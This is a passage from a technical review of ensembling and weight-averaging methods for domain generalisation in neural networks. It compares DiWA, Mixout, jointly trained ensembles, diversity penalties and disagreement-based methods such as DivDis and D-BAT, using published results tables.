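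The formula covers the variance but not the covariance, which is a larger gap. Networks that start from the same pre-trained weights may misclassify a sketch in the same way. The covariance then rises with the variance, and averaging helps little. The theory gives a plausible reason why averaging would help under diversity shift, but it doesn't predict by how much.

Colored MNIST provides a test of the other half, since it has correlation shift. The table gives accuracy (%) in the domain where colour reverses its meaning:

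| Method | Training-domain validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.3 | 21.5 |
| Moving average | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| DiWA of 20, uniform | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| DiWA, restricted | 10.0 | 21.5 |

With ordinary validation, every method does about as badly as ERM. Oracle selection for ERM can pick a network that relies less on colour, and restricted selection can do the same by averaging only a few networks. The ensemble and uniform DiWA do not improve, because they include all 20 networks, most of which classify by colour. Since the ensemble fails as badly as DiWA, distance between the weights cannot be the main reason they fail. The networks share an error, as the theory predicts, but this could have been expected without it.

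The distance between weights may explain uniform DiWA's smaller drop in the other two domains, where colour keeps the same relationship to the label. DiWA scored 2.4 and 0.7 points below ERM there, while the ensemble scored only 0.5 and 0.4 points below.

### Results on DomainBed

Ramé and colleagues ran the full DomainBed comparison with two kinds of shared start. In one, the new classifier layer begins with random weights. In the other, they first train the classifier alone with the rest of the network frozen, a step called *linear probing*, and then start every run from the result. A random classifier can distort the pre-trained features early in fine-tuning. Linear probing reduces that risk and keeps the runs closer together. The table gives accuracy on hidden domains (%), averaged over the five datasets:

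| Method | Networks used | Random classifier | Linear-probed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | best of 20 | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Moving average | best of 20 | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble | 20 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| DiWA, restricted | up to 20 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| DiWA, uniform | 20 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, uniform | 60 | 67.1 | 68.0 |

When training starts from a linear-probed classifier, the weight average of 20 networks is 0.4 points more accurate than their ensemble and needs a twentieth of the computation per prediction. It leads by 0.4 to 0.6 points on four of the five datasets and trails by 0.1 on VLCS. On some datasets these leads are about the size of the standard errors, so it's safer to say that weight averaging matched the ensemble than to say it did better.

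The 68.0% for DiWA of 60 has no matching ensemble result, because Ramé and colleagues did not run an ensemble of 60 on the whole benchmark. They did run one on OfficeHome's art domain, where going from 20 to 60 networks with a shared start added 0.4 points to both methods. The 60 networks also come from three different divisions of the source pictures into training and validation sets. Each division uses 80% of the pictures for training, so nearly every picture helps to train some of the networks. Because the divisions differ, the 60 networks have no common validation set, which rules out restricted selection.

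With a random classifier, the ensemble of 20 scores higher than uniform DiWA. The difference comes from TerraIncognita, where the ensemble scores 51.0% and DiWA 48.9%, and DomainNet, where they score 47.4% and 46.1%. Ramé and colleagues attribute DiWA's lower scores to a few bad runs. Restricted selection leaves these runs out and closes most of the gap on TerraIncognita, reaching 50.5%, and about half of it on DomainNet. The ensemble includes the same bad runs, but its accuracy falls less. With linear probing, uniform DiWA doesn't have this problem and reaches 51.4% on TerraIncognita.

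Averaging weights within a single run gives most of the gain over ERM. With linear probing, a moving average improves on ERM by 1.5 points, and DiWA of 20 networks adds another 0.5. DiWA of five networks scores 67.1%, the same as the moving average. However, the moving-average run was selected from 20 by validation accuracy, so that result also required 20 runs.

Ramé and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by building several DiWA networks from different starting points and averaging their predictions. They did not test this extension of the ensemble of averages.

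### Networks trained from scratch

Weight averaging fails when networks don't start from the same pre-trained weights. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on 200 million tokens (word fragments) of web text, varying the random initialisation and the data order. They tested the models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing scores about 33% on average. A single model with 300 million parameters scored 58.5%. Averaging the predictions of two such models raised the score to 60.4%, and averaging those of four raised it to 62.5%. Averaging the weights instead gave 35.4% with two models and 34.7% with four, little better than guessing.

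The result reversed when the models had a common start. Kim and colleagues took a pre-trained model with three billion parameters, Llama 3.2 3B, and trained copies of it further on four billion tokens of mathematical text. The table gives mean accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks (%):

| Copies | Predictions averaged | Weights averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 38.9 |
| 4 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
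| 8 | 40.6 | 41.3 |

Weight averaging is slightly ahead at every size. With eight copies, nearly all of the lead comes from one benchmark of school-level word problems, GSM8K, so the two methods are better described as tied. The models had also just trained on mathematics, so the comparison doesn't test them on a new domain.

The weights of networks trained from scratch can be hard to average even if the networks compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Its hidden units have input weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes the order to −1 and 1 but leaves the function unchanged. Averaging the two versions makes both input weights 0, so the resulting network returns zero for every input. Real networks have vast numbers of such reorderings, and separate training runs end up with different ones.

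One remedy is to reorder the units of one network to match those of the other before averaging. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) did this for 50 pairs of ResNet-20s, small image networks, trained on CIFAR-10. The networks were 16 times their usual width, because a large barrier remained after matching at one or two times the usual width. Moving each network's weights a tenth of the way towards its matched partner's raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 points, while the same move without matching lowered it by 0.07 points. Accuracy fell again towards the midpoint, which is the plain average of the weights. *BUMP* also reports that mixing weights slightly and then averaging predictions was more accurate than averaging predictions alone, so combining the two methods can help. All of these tests used in-domain images.

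Distillation can also produce a single network from an ensemble whose weights can't be averaged. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss over the best single model of that size, but required an extra training run.

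### Connectivity when the training data differ

Hepburn and colleagues tested whether differences in training data also break connectivity. They randomly split a dataset into two halves with equal numbers of each class, then trained two copies of a network from the same random initial weights, one on each half. With batches of 32 images, all their deep networks had barriers between the two copies or lost substantial accuracy when the copies' weights were averaged. Only a network with a single hidden layer stayed stable.

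Hepburn and colleagues attribute this to covariate shift between the halves. But random halves of one dataset come from the same distribution, so the result shows that training on different pictures is enough for two deep networks to end up in different basins. DiWA's 60 networks also trained on different selections of pictures and still averaged well, but they started from pre-trained weights and their selections overlapped heavily.

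Larger batches and lower learning rates reduced the barriers. Hepburn and colleagues explain this with an earlier estimate of the noise in each training step, ε(N/B − 1), where ε is the learning rate, N is the number of training pictures and B is the batch size. With 25,000 pictures and a learning rate of 0.001, the noise is 0.78 for batches of 32 and 0.02 for batches of 1,024. Less noise keeps the two copies on similar paths, which makes their weights easier to average and their predictions more alike.

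A low barrier does not guarantee that the averaged network will be accurate. In one experiment, Hepburn and colleagues trained copies of a network on satellite images taken in different wavelengths of light, and tested them on images from both. The barriers were close to zero, yet performance dropped by up to 15% at points between the two copies' weights, and by more when the wavelengths were further apart. In another experiment, a network with three hidden layers lost about 16% of its accuracy at a point where the barrier was zero. Overfitting had already made the test loss of both copies so high that averaging them did not raise it further. Anyone averaging networks should therefore check the accuracy of the result as well as the barrier, and in domain generalisation they can do so only on the training domains.

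Hepburn and colleagues also compared ensembles of networks from one basin with ensembles of networks from different random starts. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, members from one basin gave the same wrong answer 19.7% of the time, against 10.5% for members from different starts. Averaging predictions gave 72.2% accuracy with one basin and 78.2% with several. The comparison overstates how much accuracy is lost by staying in one basin, because the one-basin ensemble needed only two training runs (the other members were points on the line between the two networks) and the other ensemble needed more. Still, it fits the results on OfficeHome's art domain, where the ensemble gained from different starts.

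### Soups that gain little

Even connected networks don't always improve when averaged. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) fine-tuned a small model for multiple-choice questions four times from the same checkpoint, changing only the random seed. The average of the four was 0.3 points more accurate than its members on 743 questions, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +1.3, so the experiment shows no measurable gain. The members were about 92% accurate, and two members gave different answers to only 9.5% of the test questions, which left few errors to cancel. Under another training recipe, which included randomised names for the answer options, averaging pairs of models trained with different seeds raised accuracy by 1.1 points (interval +0.6 to +1.7).

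Khan and colleagues then combined four versions of the model, each trained for a different skill. The weight average kept 52% of the accuracy that the specialists gained in their own skills. Ensembles of predictions kept between 26% and 54%, depending on how they combined the answers, and needed four or five times as much computation per question. Training one model on all the data together achieved more than 100% of the gains. The data were synthetic, with labels from a language model, and most of the test questions resembled the training questions. Even so, joint training may be better than any combination of specialists if the data are available in one place.

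Buades and Lisani tested averaging under natural distribution shift, using two CLIP networks fine-tuned on ImageNet. The averaged network scored 79.0% on ImageNet, compared with 78.2% and 78.4% for the two networks. On three shifted versions of ImageNet, which include sketches and other renditions, its mean score was 43.6%, compared with 41.3% and 41.9%, so averaging helped more under shift. But the original CLIP network scored 47.2% on the shifted sets, so averaging recovered less than half of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning. Buades and Lisani did better by searching for weights between the fine-tuned and original networks, but they guided the search with labelled pictures from the shifted sets, which domain generalisation does not allow.

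### Accuracy and cost

*High-Rate Mixout* compares the methods on all five DomainBed datasets and counts their costs relative to one ERM run. The accuracies are averages over the hidden domains (%):

| Method | Training cost | Cost per prediction | ResNet-50 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 | 67.8 | 65.4 |
| Ensemble of 18 | 18 | 18 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| DiWA of 18 | 18 | 1 | 69.0 | 67.1 |
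| High-rate Mixout | about 0.7 | 1 | 69.1 | 66.3 |

DiWA and the ensemble are again practically tied. DiWA is ahead on TerraIncognita with both architectures and behind on DomainNet.

Mixout trains faster than ERM because the swapped weights need no gradients, which cuts the computation for the backward pass by up to 45%. On the ResNet-50, Mixout scores 0.5 points below DiWA with TerraIncognita excluded. On the transformer, it scores about 0.7 points below DiWA and the ensemble. It achieves a good part of their improvement with about a twenty-fifth of the training compute, which makes it attractive when 18 runs are not feasible.

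The figure of 18 for training compute can be misleading, however. DiWA and the ensemble both use networks from a hyperparameter search. Someone who has to run that search anyway will already have trained the networks, and averaging their weights takes almost no extra compute. A search over 18 Mixout runs would take about as much compute as 13 ERM runs.

When networks share a pre-trained start and similar settings, the evidence favours averaging their weights, since the result is about as accurate as an ensemble and takes far less compute to run. If the networks have different starts or architectures, averaging predictions is safer. The table compares the options for M training runs. None of them can remove an error that all the networks share, so they all fail when every network relies on the same misleading cue and that cue reverses its meaning.

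| Method | Conditions | Training runs | Networks run per prediction | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | Pre-trained start | 1 | 1 | Checkpoints from one run make similar errors |
| High-rate Mixout | Pre-trained start; suitable swap rate | 1, at about 0.7 of the usual cost | 1 | Gain varies with dataset and architecture |
| DiWA | Same architecture and starting weights, including the classifier; mild hyperparameters | M | 1 | Different starts, extreme settings or a few bad runs can ruin the average |
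| Ensemble of predictions | Same set of classes | M | M | Cost rises with every member; a shared start limits variety |
| Ensemble of averages | Same set of classes; pre-trained start for each run | M | M | Same cost as an ordinary ensemble; smaller gain over one averaged network |

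## Training ensemble members to disagree

Because averaging cannot remove errors that all members share, researchers have tried training the members together and rewarding them for disagreement.

### Adding a diversity term

Instead of minimising each member's own loss, *joint training* minimises the loss of the members' averaged prediction. This seems the better target, since that loss is what counts when someone uses the ensemble. The two objectives differ only by the Jensen gap, and a weight β moves smoothly from one to the other:

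objective = mean member loss − β · Jensen gap = (1 − β) · mean member loss + β · ensemble loss.

Setting β to 0 gives independent training and setting it to 1 gives joint training. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, prove that β must not go above 1. To see why, suppose the right answer is 10 and two members predict 10 + c and 10 − c. Their mean squared error is c² and so is the gap, which makes the objective (1 − β)c². If β is below 1, the best value of c is 0. If β is above 1, the objective falls without limit as c grows, so training would keep pushing the members apart. If β is exactly 1, every value of c is equally good, which also causes problems.

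### Encouraging and discouraging disagreement

Abe and colleagues tested four measures of diversity as training terms. To encourage disagreement, they subtracted a multiple of the measure from the mean member loss, and to discourage it they added one. (They label encouragement with negative values of a strength γ, although their general formula, as printed, has the sign the other way round.) The last column below gives each measure's value for two members that choose between two classes and give the right one probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5:

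| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen gap | mean member cross-entropy minus the ensemble's | 0.057 |
| Variance | sample variance of the members' probabilities for the right class, divided by twice the largest of them | 0.061 |
| Uniform Jensen–Shannon | entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' mean entropy | 0.193 |
| One-versus-all Jensen–Shannon | mean Jensen–Shannon divergence between each member and the average of the others | 0.193 |

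Like the Jensen gap, the variance depends only on the probabilities members assign to the correct class. The two Jensen–Shannon measures compare members' probabilities across all classes, and differ only when the ensemble has more than two members.

Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The ImageNet ensembles had three members and the rest had four. The members of each ensemble shared one architecture, and the ensemble averaged their predicted probabilities. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11, WideResNet and DenseNet. They counted an ensemble as better or worse than an ordinary one only if their test accuracies differed by more than two standard errors.

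Whether encouraging disagreement helped depended on network size. It improved 73% of 86 small-network ensembles, but worsened 61% of 134 large-network ensembles and made no significant difference to another 29%. Some large-network ensembles ended up less accurate than a single network. Discouraging disagreement had roughly the opposite effect, worsening 56% of 82 small-network ensembles and leaving 74% of 149 large-network ensembles similar or better.

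The breakdown by measure, for ensembles with encouragement, is below. Its totals differ from the overall counts by an ensemble or two.

| Measure encouraged | Small networks: better | Small networks: worse | Large networks: better | Large networks: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen gap | 17 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 3 of 34 | 23 of 34 |
| Variance | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Uniform Jensen–Shannon | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 34 | 17 of 34 |
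| One-versus-all Jensen–Shannon | 10 of 23 | 11 of 23 | 1 of 31 | 18 of 31 |

All four measures did more harm than good in large networks. In small networks, the benefit depended on the measure, and the one-versus-all measure hurt about as often as it helped.

The percentages pool results from many strengths of encouragement to disagree, and a study that tried only weak ones would have counted fewer failures. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ensembles of four all came from the same five networks, so they shared most of their members. The band around their accuracy may therefore be too narrow, and some of the apparent gains and losses may be due to chance.

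On ImageNet, Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-18s with the Jensen gap as the diversity term. Accuracy was 71.49% without the term, 71.10% with β at 0.5 and 70.16% with β at 0.9. Slightly discouraging diversity gave 71.37%. These runs have no error bars, so the 0.12-point drop from discouraging diversity may be noise, but the 1.3-point drop with β at 0.9 is less likely to be.

Abe and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 ensembles on CIFAR10.1, a newer set of photographs of the same ten classes on which networks do somewhat worse. As on CIFAR-10, encouraging disagreement lowered the accuracy of large-network ensembles, and mildly discouraging disagreement sometimes raised it. This is the experiment's only test of jointly trained ensembles under shift, and the shift is small, so it is weak evidence about a change from photographs to sketches.

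A test on tabular data suggests that the effect of encouraging disagreement changes gradually with network size. The networks predicted the type of forest cover on a piece of land, and ranged from two layers of 32 units to eight layers of 1,024. Encouraging disagreement helped the smallest networks and harmed the largest at every strength. In networks with eight layers of 512 units, moderate encouragement helped but stronger encouragement hurt.

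### Why large networks lose

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the members are already confidently correct. If all four members give the correct class a probability of 1, they can disagree only if at least one gives it a lower probability. If one member's probability drops to 0.6, the mean member loss rises by 0.128 but the Jensen gap rises by only 0.022, so the ensemble's loss increases from zero to 0.105.

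Less confident members have more room to disagree without getting worse on average. If all four give the right class a probability of 0.3, the mean member loss and the ensemble's loss are both 1.20. If one member then rises to 0.6 and another falls to 0.2, the members disagree more, but their mean loss drops to 1.13 and the ensemble's loss drops to 1.05.

Large networks make many confident predictions. In an ensemble of ResNet-50s on ImageNet, about 55% of predictions had a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were right. Small networks make fewer confident predictions, so training them to disagree puts fewer correct predictions at risk.

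Encouragement would still pay if it made members disagree only where they would otherwise be wrong. Abe and colleagues checked this with a measure that they call *counterfactual accuracy*:

1. Train one ensemble with encouragement and another without.
2. For each test picture, calculate the Jensen gap of the encouraged ensemble.
3. Look up whether the ordinary ensemble classified that picture correctly.
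4. Estimate how the ordinary ensemble's accuracy varies with the encouraged ensemble's gap.

Training added disagreement mostly on pictures that the ordinary ensemble had classified correctly. The stronger the encouragement to disagree, the more of the pictures with the largest gaps were ones the ordinary ensemble had got right.

The same thing happened in small networks and in random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees that each see a random part of the data. The test therefore shows where the extra disagreement occurs, but not why small networks still benefit. Abe and colleagues argue that they benefit because they are less confident, but they did not separate the effect of confidence from that of size, and they name this as a question for later work.

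Their explanation also allows for a different result on a new domain. On TerraIncognita, for example, an ordinary network misclassifies about half of the held-out pictures, so ensemble members have far more errors to offset. But the diversity term acts on the training pictures, which a large network soon classifies almost perfectly, and members that give up accuracy on those pictures in order to disagree may be less accurate everywhere.

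It is less clear why discouraging disagreement sometimes helps. Abe and colleagues suggest that it lowers the variance of the members' predictions, much as making the networks larger does, but they have not tested the idea.

### Learner collusion

Jeffares and colleagues found a second problem, which appears when training is fully joint. They trained ensembles of eight architectures on ImageNet, once independently and once jointly, and judged both by the accuracy of the averaged prediction. Independent training won every time, by between 4.2 and 13.6 points. Five of the results, in percent, are:

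| Ensemble | Independent training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ResNet-18s | 68.1 | 62.7 |
| 3 ResNet-34s | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| 10 half-width ShuffleNets | 61.0 | 53.4 |
| 5 SqueezeNets | 56.3 | 42.7 |
| 3 MobileViTs | 61.3 | 54.7 |

Joint training thus did worse on the very quantity that it minimises. Jeffares and colleagues attribute this to *learner collusion*, in which members shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average. The case with two members and a right answer of 10 shows how cheap this is:

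| Members' predictions | Mean member error | Jensen gap | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 and 15 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| −90 and 110 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

Joint training depends only on the last column, so it doesn't favour the first row over the others. The disagreement in the other rows doesn't help, because the ensemble would make the same predictions without it. If the shifts are the same for every input, the ensemble is equivalent to a single model, which is more likely to overfit than an average of different ones. If the shifts vary with the input, they may also fail to cancel on new data. For example, if two members should be off by −100 and +100 but are instead off by −100 and +120, their average is off by 10, giving a squared error of 100.

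To look for such shifts, Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles of small networks on four tabular regression datasets, raising β from 0 to 1 in steps. Three results point to collusion:

- On test data, the Jensen gap stayed low for most values of β and shot up close to 1, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error.
- They then subtracted from each member the constant amount by which its predictions differed, on average, from the ensemble's. This leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, yet it typically removed about half of the gap under joint training.
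- When they dropped 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random, the error rose sharply for values of β near 1 and very little elsewhere. Members that cancel one another's shifts cannot do without one another.

The sudden rise near 1 has a neat explanation for squared error. Jeffares and colleagues show that the objective with weight β is equivalent to training each member separately towards a shifted target,

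y + α(y − f̄), with β = 1 − 1/(1 + α)²,

where y is the right answer and f̄ the ensemble's prediction. Suppose that the right answer is 10 and the ensemble predicts 9. At β = 0.75, α is 1 and the members' target is 11. At β = 0.99, α is 9 and the target is 19. As β approaches 1, α grows without limit, and so does the shift that each member aims for whenever the ensemble is slightly wrong.

Jeffares and colleagues compared training and test loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jointly trained ensembles reduced their training loss more slowly than independently trained ones, and the difference between their training and test loss kept growing after it had levelled off for the independent ensembles. The Jensen gap rose early in training and the members' losses fell only later, which fits the idea that disagreement is easier to produce than accuracy.

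Collusion is not always harmful. On one regression dataset of Facebook posts, the gap grew sharply but the test error hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to a single feature containing almost all the useful information, so real diversity would not have helped either.

One possible remedy is to leave out a random part of the ensemble at each training step, so that one member's shift is not reliably cancelled by another's. When Jeffares and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, it reduced the gap but did not improve the ensemble, because each member trained on fewer batches and became less accurate. In a different experiment, with small convolutional networks, test loss was lowest at values of β between 0 and 1. This agrees with Abe and colleagues' findings in small networks and suggests that a moderate diversity term can help where full joint training fails.

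### Tuning the ensemble as a whole

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, take a milder approach. They train the members independently, without a diversity term, but use the ensemble's validation loss to choose the weight decay, when to stop training, and the temperature. The temperature is a number that divides the logits to correct a model's confidence.

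The best setting for one network may not be the best for an ensemble. A network that trains a little too long starts to overfit, but networks from different runs overfit in different ways, so averaging their predictions cancels part of the resulting error. Stopping each network at its own best point can therefore be too early for the ensemble. Joint early stopping instead trains all members until the loss of their averaged prediction stops improving.

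Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared joint and individual tuning on image, graph, tabular and text classification. Joint tuning generally matched or beat individual tuning, though the gain varied considerably between tasks. The benefit was clearest for early stopping and temperature. For weight decay, it was mixed and mostly limited to calibration. Tuning weight decay jointly also takes much more compute, because each candidate value requires training a full ensemble.

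Joint tuning also needs validation examples that no member has trained on, and a common validation set leaves all members with the same, smaller training set. As a compromise, Fredsgaard and Schmidt hold out a different validation set for each member, with partial overlap between the sets.

This procedure leaves little room for collusion, because it uses the ensemble's loss to choose a few numbers on held-out data and never trains the members to cancel one another's shifts. But the held-out data resemble the training data, so a researcher in domain generalisation could not be sure that the chosen settings suit the hidden domain, which is a common problem in the field.

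Validation data can also be used to decide whether to encourage disagreement at all. In *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026) study texts that human annotators often label differently, such as possible hate speech. They keep the trained members fixed and learn only how many to use and how to weight them, with a term that rewards or penalises differences between members' predictions, depending on the validation data. They report cross-entropy 40% to 78% lower than with other methods for such data. This does not contradict the results of Abe and colleagues, because encouraging disagreement cannot move confident members away from the right answer when a task has no single right answer.

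### Regression and label smoothing

If disagreement hurts an ensemble because its members' predictions are confident and correct, it should hurt less when the outputs have no upper limit. A member that predicts a number can err above or below the right answer, and another member's opposite error can offset it. Abe and colleagues tested this by training large WideResNets and DenseNets on squared error instead of cross-entropy, using CIFAR-10 and a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes. Encouraging disagreement improved 12 of the 16 ensembles.

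The task was still classification, so this is evidence about the loss more than about regression in general. Jeffares and colleagues did find collusion in real regression problems. Both findings can be true, because the gap in the regression experiments grew sharply only when training was close to fully joint.

*Label smoothing* provides another test. It makes a network less confident by setting the target probability for the right class slightly below 1 and sharing the remainder among the other classes. By the same argument, it should make encouragement less harmful. Abe and colleagues found that mild smoothing reduced the harm, but accuracy still fell as encouragement grew, so the result supports their explanation only weakly. They suggest trying stronger smoothing.

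### Disagreement on unlabelled pictures from the new domain

Other methods let the members agree on the training pictures and train them to disagree only on unlabelled pictures from the new domain. These methods target a different kind of error, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) illustrate in *Diversify and Disambiguate* with training pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can classify all of them correctly by the animal or by the background. Ordinary training tends to make every member rely on whichever cue is simpler.

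Their method, DivDis, uses one network body with several output layers, or *heads*, normally two. It works as follows:

1. Train every head to classify the labelled training pictures correctly.
2. At the same time, show the heads unlabelled pictures from the new domain and train them to give statistically independent answers.
3. If necessary, add a term that keeps each head's overall share of cows and camels close to an expected value. Without it, a head could call every new picture a cow.
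4. Sort the new pictures by how much the heads disagree, obtain labels for a few at the top of the list (16 by default), and keep the head that classifies those best.

Step 2 minimises the *mutual information* between two heads' answers a and b,

Σ p(a, b) · ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of new pictures on which one head answers a and the other b. This is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Suppose the new pictures show cows and camels on grass and on sand, in four equal parts. A head that classifies by animal could then have one of three partners:

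| Partner of the animal head | Share of pictures with different answers | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of it | 0 | 0.69 |
| A head that gives the opposite answer on every new picture | 1 | 0.69 |
| A head that classifies by background | 0.5 | 0 |

The opposite head disagrees most, but it still relies on the animal and so adds no new cue. A mutual information penalty is as high for this head as for an exact copy. The penalty is lower for the background head, even though that head disagrees on only half of the pictures.

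Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures in which the background, land or water, usually matches the type of bird. DivDis improved accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background by more than 15% when no background labels were available for tuning. In experiments where the misleading cue matched the label in every training picture, DivDis with four labels from the new domain beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

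The method produces a single head rather than an ensemble. Averaging the two heads would not work, because they give opposite predictions for a cow in the desert and their average would be close to a tie. Choosing between them therefore requires the labels in step 4, unless a person can tell the heads apart in another way. Lee and colleagues suggest looking at which part of a training picture each head responds to. The method also needs some ambiguity in the training data, because the heads will not become diverse if only one way of classifying the pictures gives a low loss.

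Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train complete networks one after another in a method called D-BAT. The first trains normally. The second trains on the same labelled pictures, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled ones. For two classes, 0 and 1, the penalty for one picture is

−ln[p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. If the first network is 90% sure of a cow, the penalty is 1.71 when the second is also 90% sure of a cow and 0.20 when it is 90% sure of a camel. Pagliardini and colleagues first tried training both networks at once, but found this unstable.

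Pagliardini and colleagues justify the penalty with a worst-case argument. They assume that some network fits both the old pictures and the new ones, whose correct labels are unknown. If so, the first network's error on the new pictures cannot exceed its disagreement there with the most different network that still fits the training data. Training the second network is an attempt to find that network. The argument does not apply if no network fits both domains, as when the same picture has different labels in each.

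The penalty can also push the second network towards wrong answers, for example if the unlabelled pictures include cows on grass, which the first network classifies correctly. Only the training loss counteracts this, so the balance between the two terms matters. In their survey of such methods, Abe and colleagues summarise D-BAT's accuracy gain as about 1% on five of six datasets and under 10% on the sixth.

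Both methods are consistent with the findings on large networks, because they don't train members to disagree on labelled pictures that the members already classify correctly. But both need unlabelled pictures from the new domain, so they solve an easier problem than domain generalisation. Pagliardini and colleagues avoided the need for new-domain data in one two-dimensional toy problem by altering training points to produce the extra inputs.

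### Losses that do not maximise disagreement

Two models either give the same answer or they don't, and gradient descent cannot optimise a yes-or-no outcome directly, so researchers train on smooth substitutes called *surrogates*. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) asked whether minimising a surrogate maximises the *disagreement discrepancy*, which is how much more often a second model disagrees with a reference model on new data than on the original data.

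They proved that two common surrogates, one by Rosenfeld and Garg and one by Ginsberg and colleagues, are consistent with two classes but *inconsistent* with more. With more than two classes, optimising either surrogate may not maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

With more than two classes, the surrogate by Ginsberg and colleagues can leave the second model agreeing with the reference when it should disagree. Suppose there are five classes and the reference answer for an input is "cow". If the reward for disagreeing there on the new data is twice the penalty on the old, the second model should disagree. But the surrogate rewards it for spreading probability evenly over the four other classes. Its best prediction is one third for "cow" and one sixth for each of the others, so "cow" is still the most probable class and the model agrees with the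 reference. With only two classes, the other class would get the remaining two thirds, and the model would disagree.

Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of the reference answer, and state that it is consistent for any number of classes. The example casts some doubt on this. The best value of p is again one third, and the loss does not depend on how the other two thirds are divided. A model can therefore minimise the loss and disagree with the reference answer, if one class gets most of the two thirds, or minimise it and still agree, if the other four classes share them equally.

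In tests over 130 combinations of model and shift, it reached a larger discrepancy than any other surrogate in almost 80% of cases. It was also better at detecting harmful shifts in heart-disease records with five levels of severity. With ten new records, the area under the detection curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, rose from 0.82 to 0.91.

These tests did not measure the accuracy of ensembles. Marchant and colleagues note that D-BAT's loss has no proof of consistency, but they do not prove it inconsistent. When there are more than two classes, D-BAT treats the first network's answer as one class and all other classes together as the second. If the first network is certain of its answer, the penalty becomes −ln(1 − p) here as well, so the second network is just as free to spread its probability without changing its answer.

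## Choosing ensemble members for variety or for accuracy

Training large networks to disagree usually makes them less accurate. Someone who already has a collection of trained networks can get variety without this loss of accuracy, because two networks with different architectures may be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. But the networks in a collection that differ most from each other are often not the most accurate.

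### Mixed ensembles from a pool of networks

Abe and colleagues studied this choice with 304 independently trained networks, covering 31 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. They built two types of ensemble, each with four networks. *Mixed* ensembles combined networks drawn at random from a group with similar performance, and there were 1,050 of these for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet. *Uniform* ensembles combined separately trained networks of the same architecture, and there were 22 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet.

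They then compared each ensemble's cross-entropy with the mean cross-entropy of its members, and measured disagreement by the Jensen gap. Besides the ordinary test images, they used CINIC10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but includes images from ImageNet, and ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet images.

Among ensembles with equally good members, mixed ones generally had a slightly lower loss, but the gap shrank as the members improved. Weak architectures such as AlexNet and VGG-11 disagreed a good deal, while strong ones such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 made very similar predictions. The best ensembles usually had the best members and very small gaps, on both ordinary and shifted images.

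Abe and colleagues call this an opportunity cost. Choosing networks for variety can mean passing over better ones, though variety itself does no harm here. For example, four weak networks with a mean loss of 1.2 and a gap of 0.3 have an ensemble loss of 0.9, while four strong ones with a mean loss of 0.8 and a gap of 0.05 have an ensemble loss of 0.75.

No ensemble in the experiment combined a strong network with a much weaker but very different one, because all four members of each ensemble came from the same performance group. The experiment's distribution shifts were also milder than a change from photographs to sketches.

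### Why the best forest is the most varied

Random forests behave in the opposite way. When Abe and colleagues varied the depth of the trees, the forest with the lowest loss also had the largest Jensen gap.

They used *random-feature classifiers* to find where the pattern changes. These classifiers pass the input through a fixed random transformation and train only a linear layer on the result. The number of random features sets the model's capacity. The *interpolation threshold* is the size at which the model is just large enough to classify every training example correctly.

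On handwritten digits, ensembles of these classifiers kept improving as their members got larger. Below the threshold, they improved because larger members disagreed more. Above it, larger members disagreed less, but the ensembles still improved because each member was better individually.

Linear regression shows why disagreement peaks near the threshold. Suppose there are *n* training examples and *p* independent, normally distributed features, and the labels contain noise with variance σ². With fewer features than examples, least squares has a single solution, and the noise gives its predictions an average variance of

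σ² · p/(n − p − 1), for p < n − 1.

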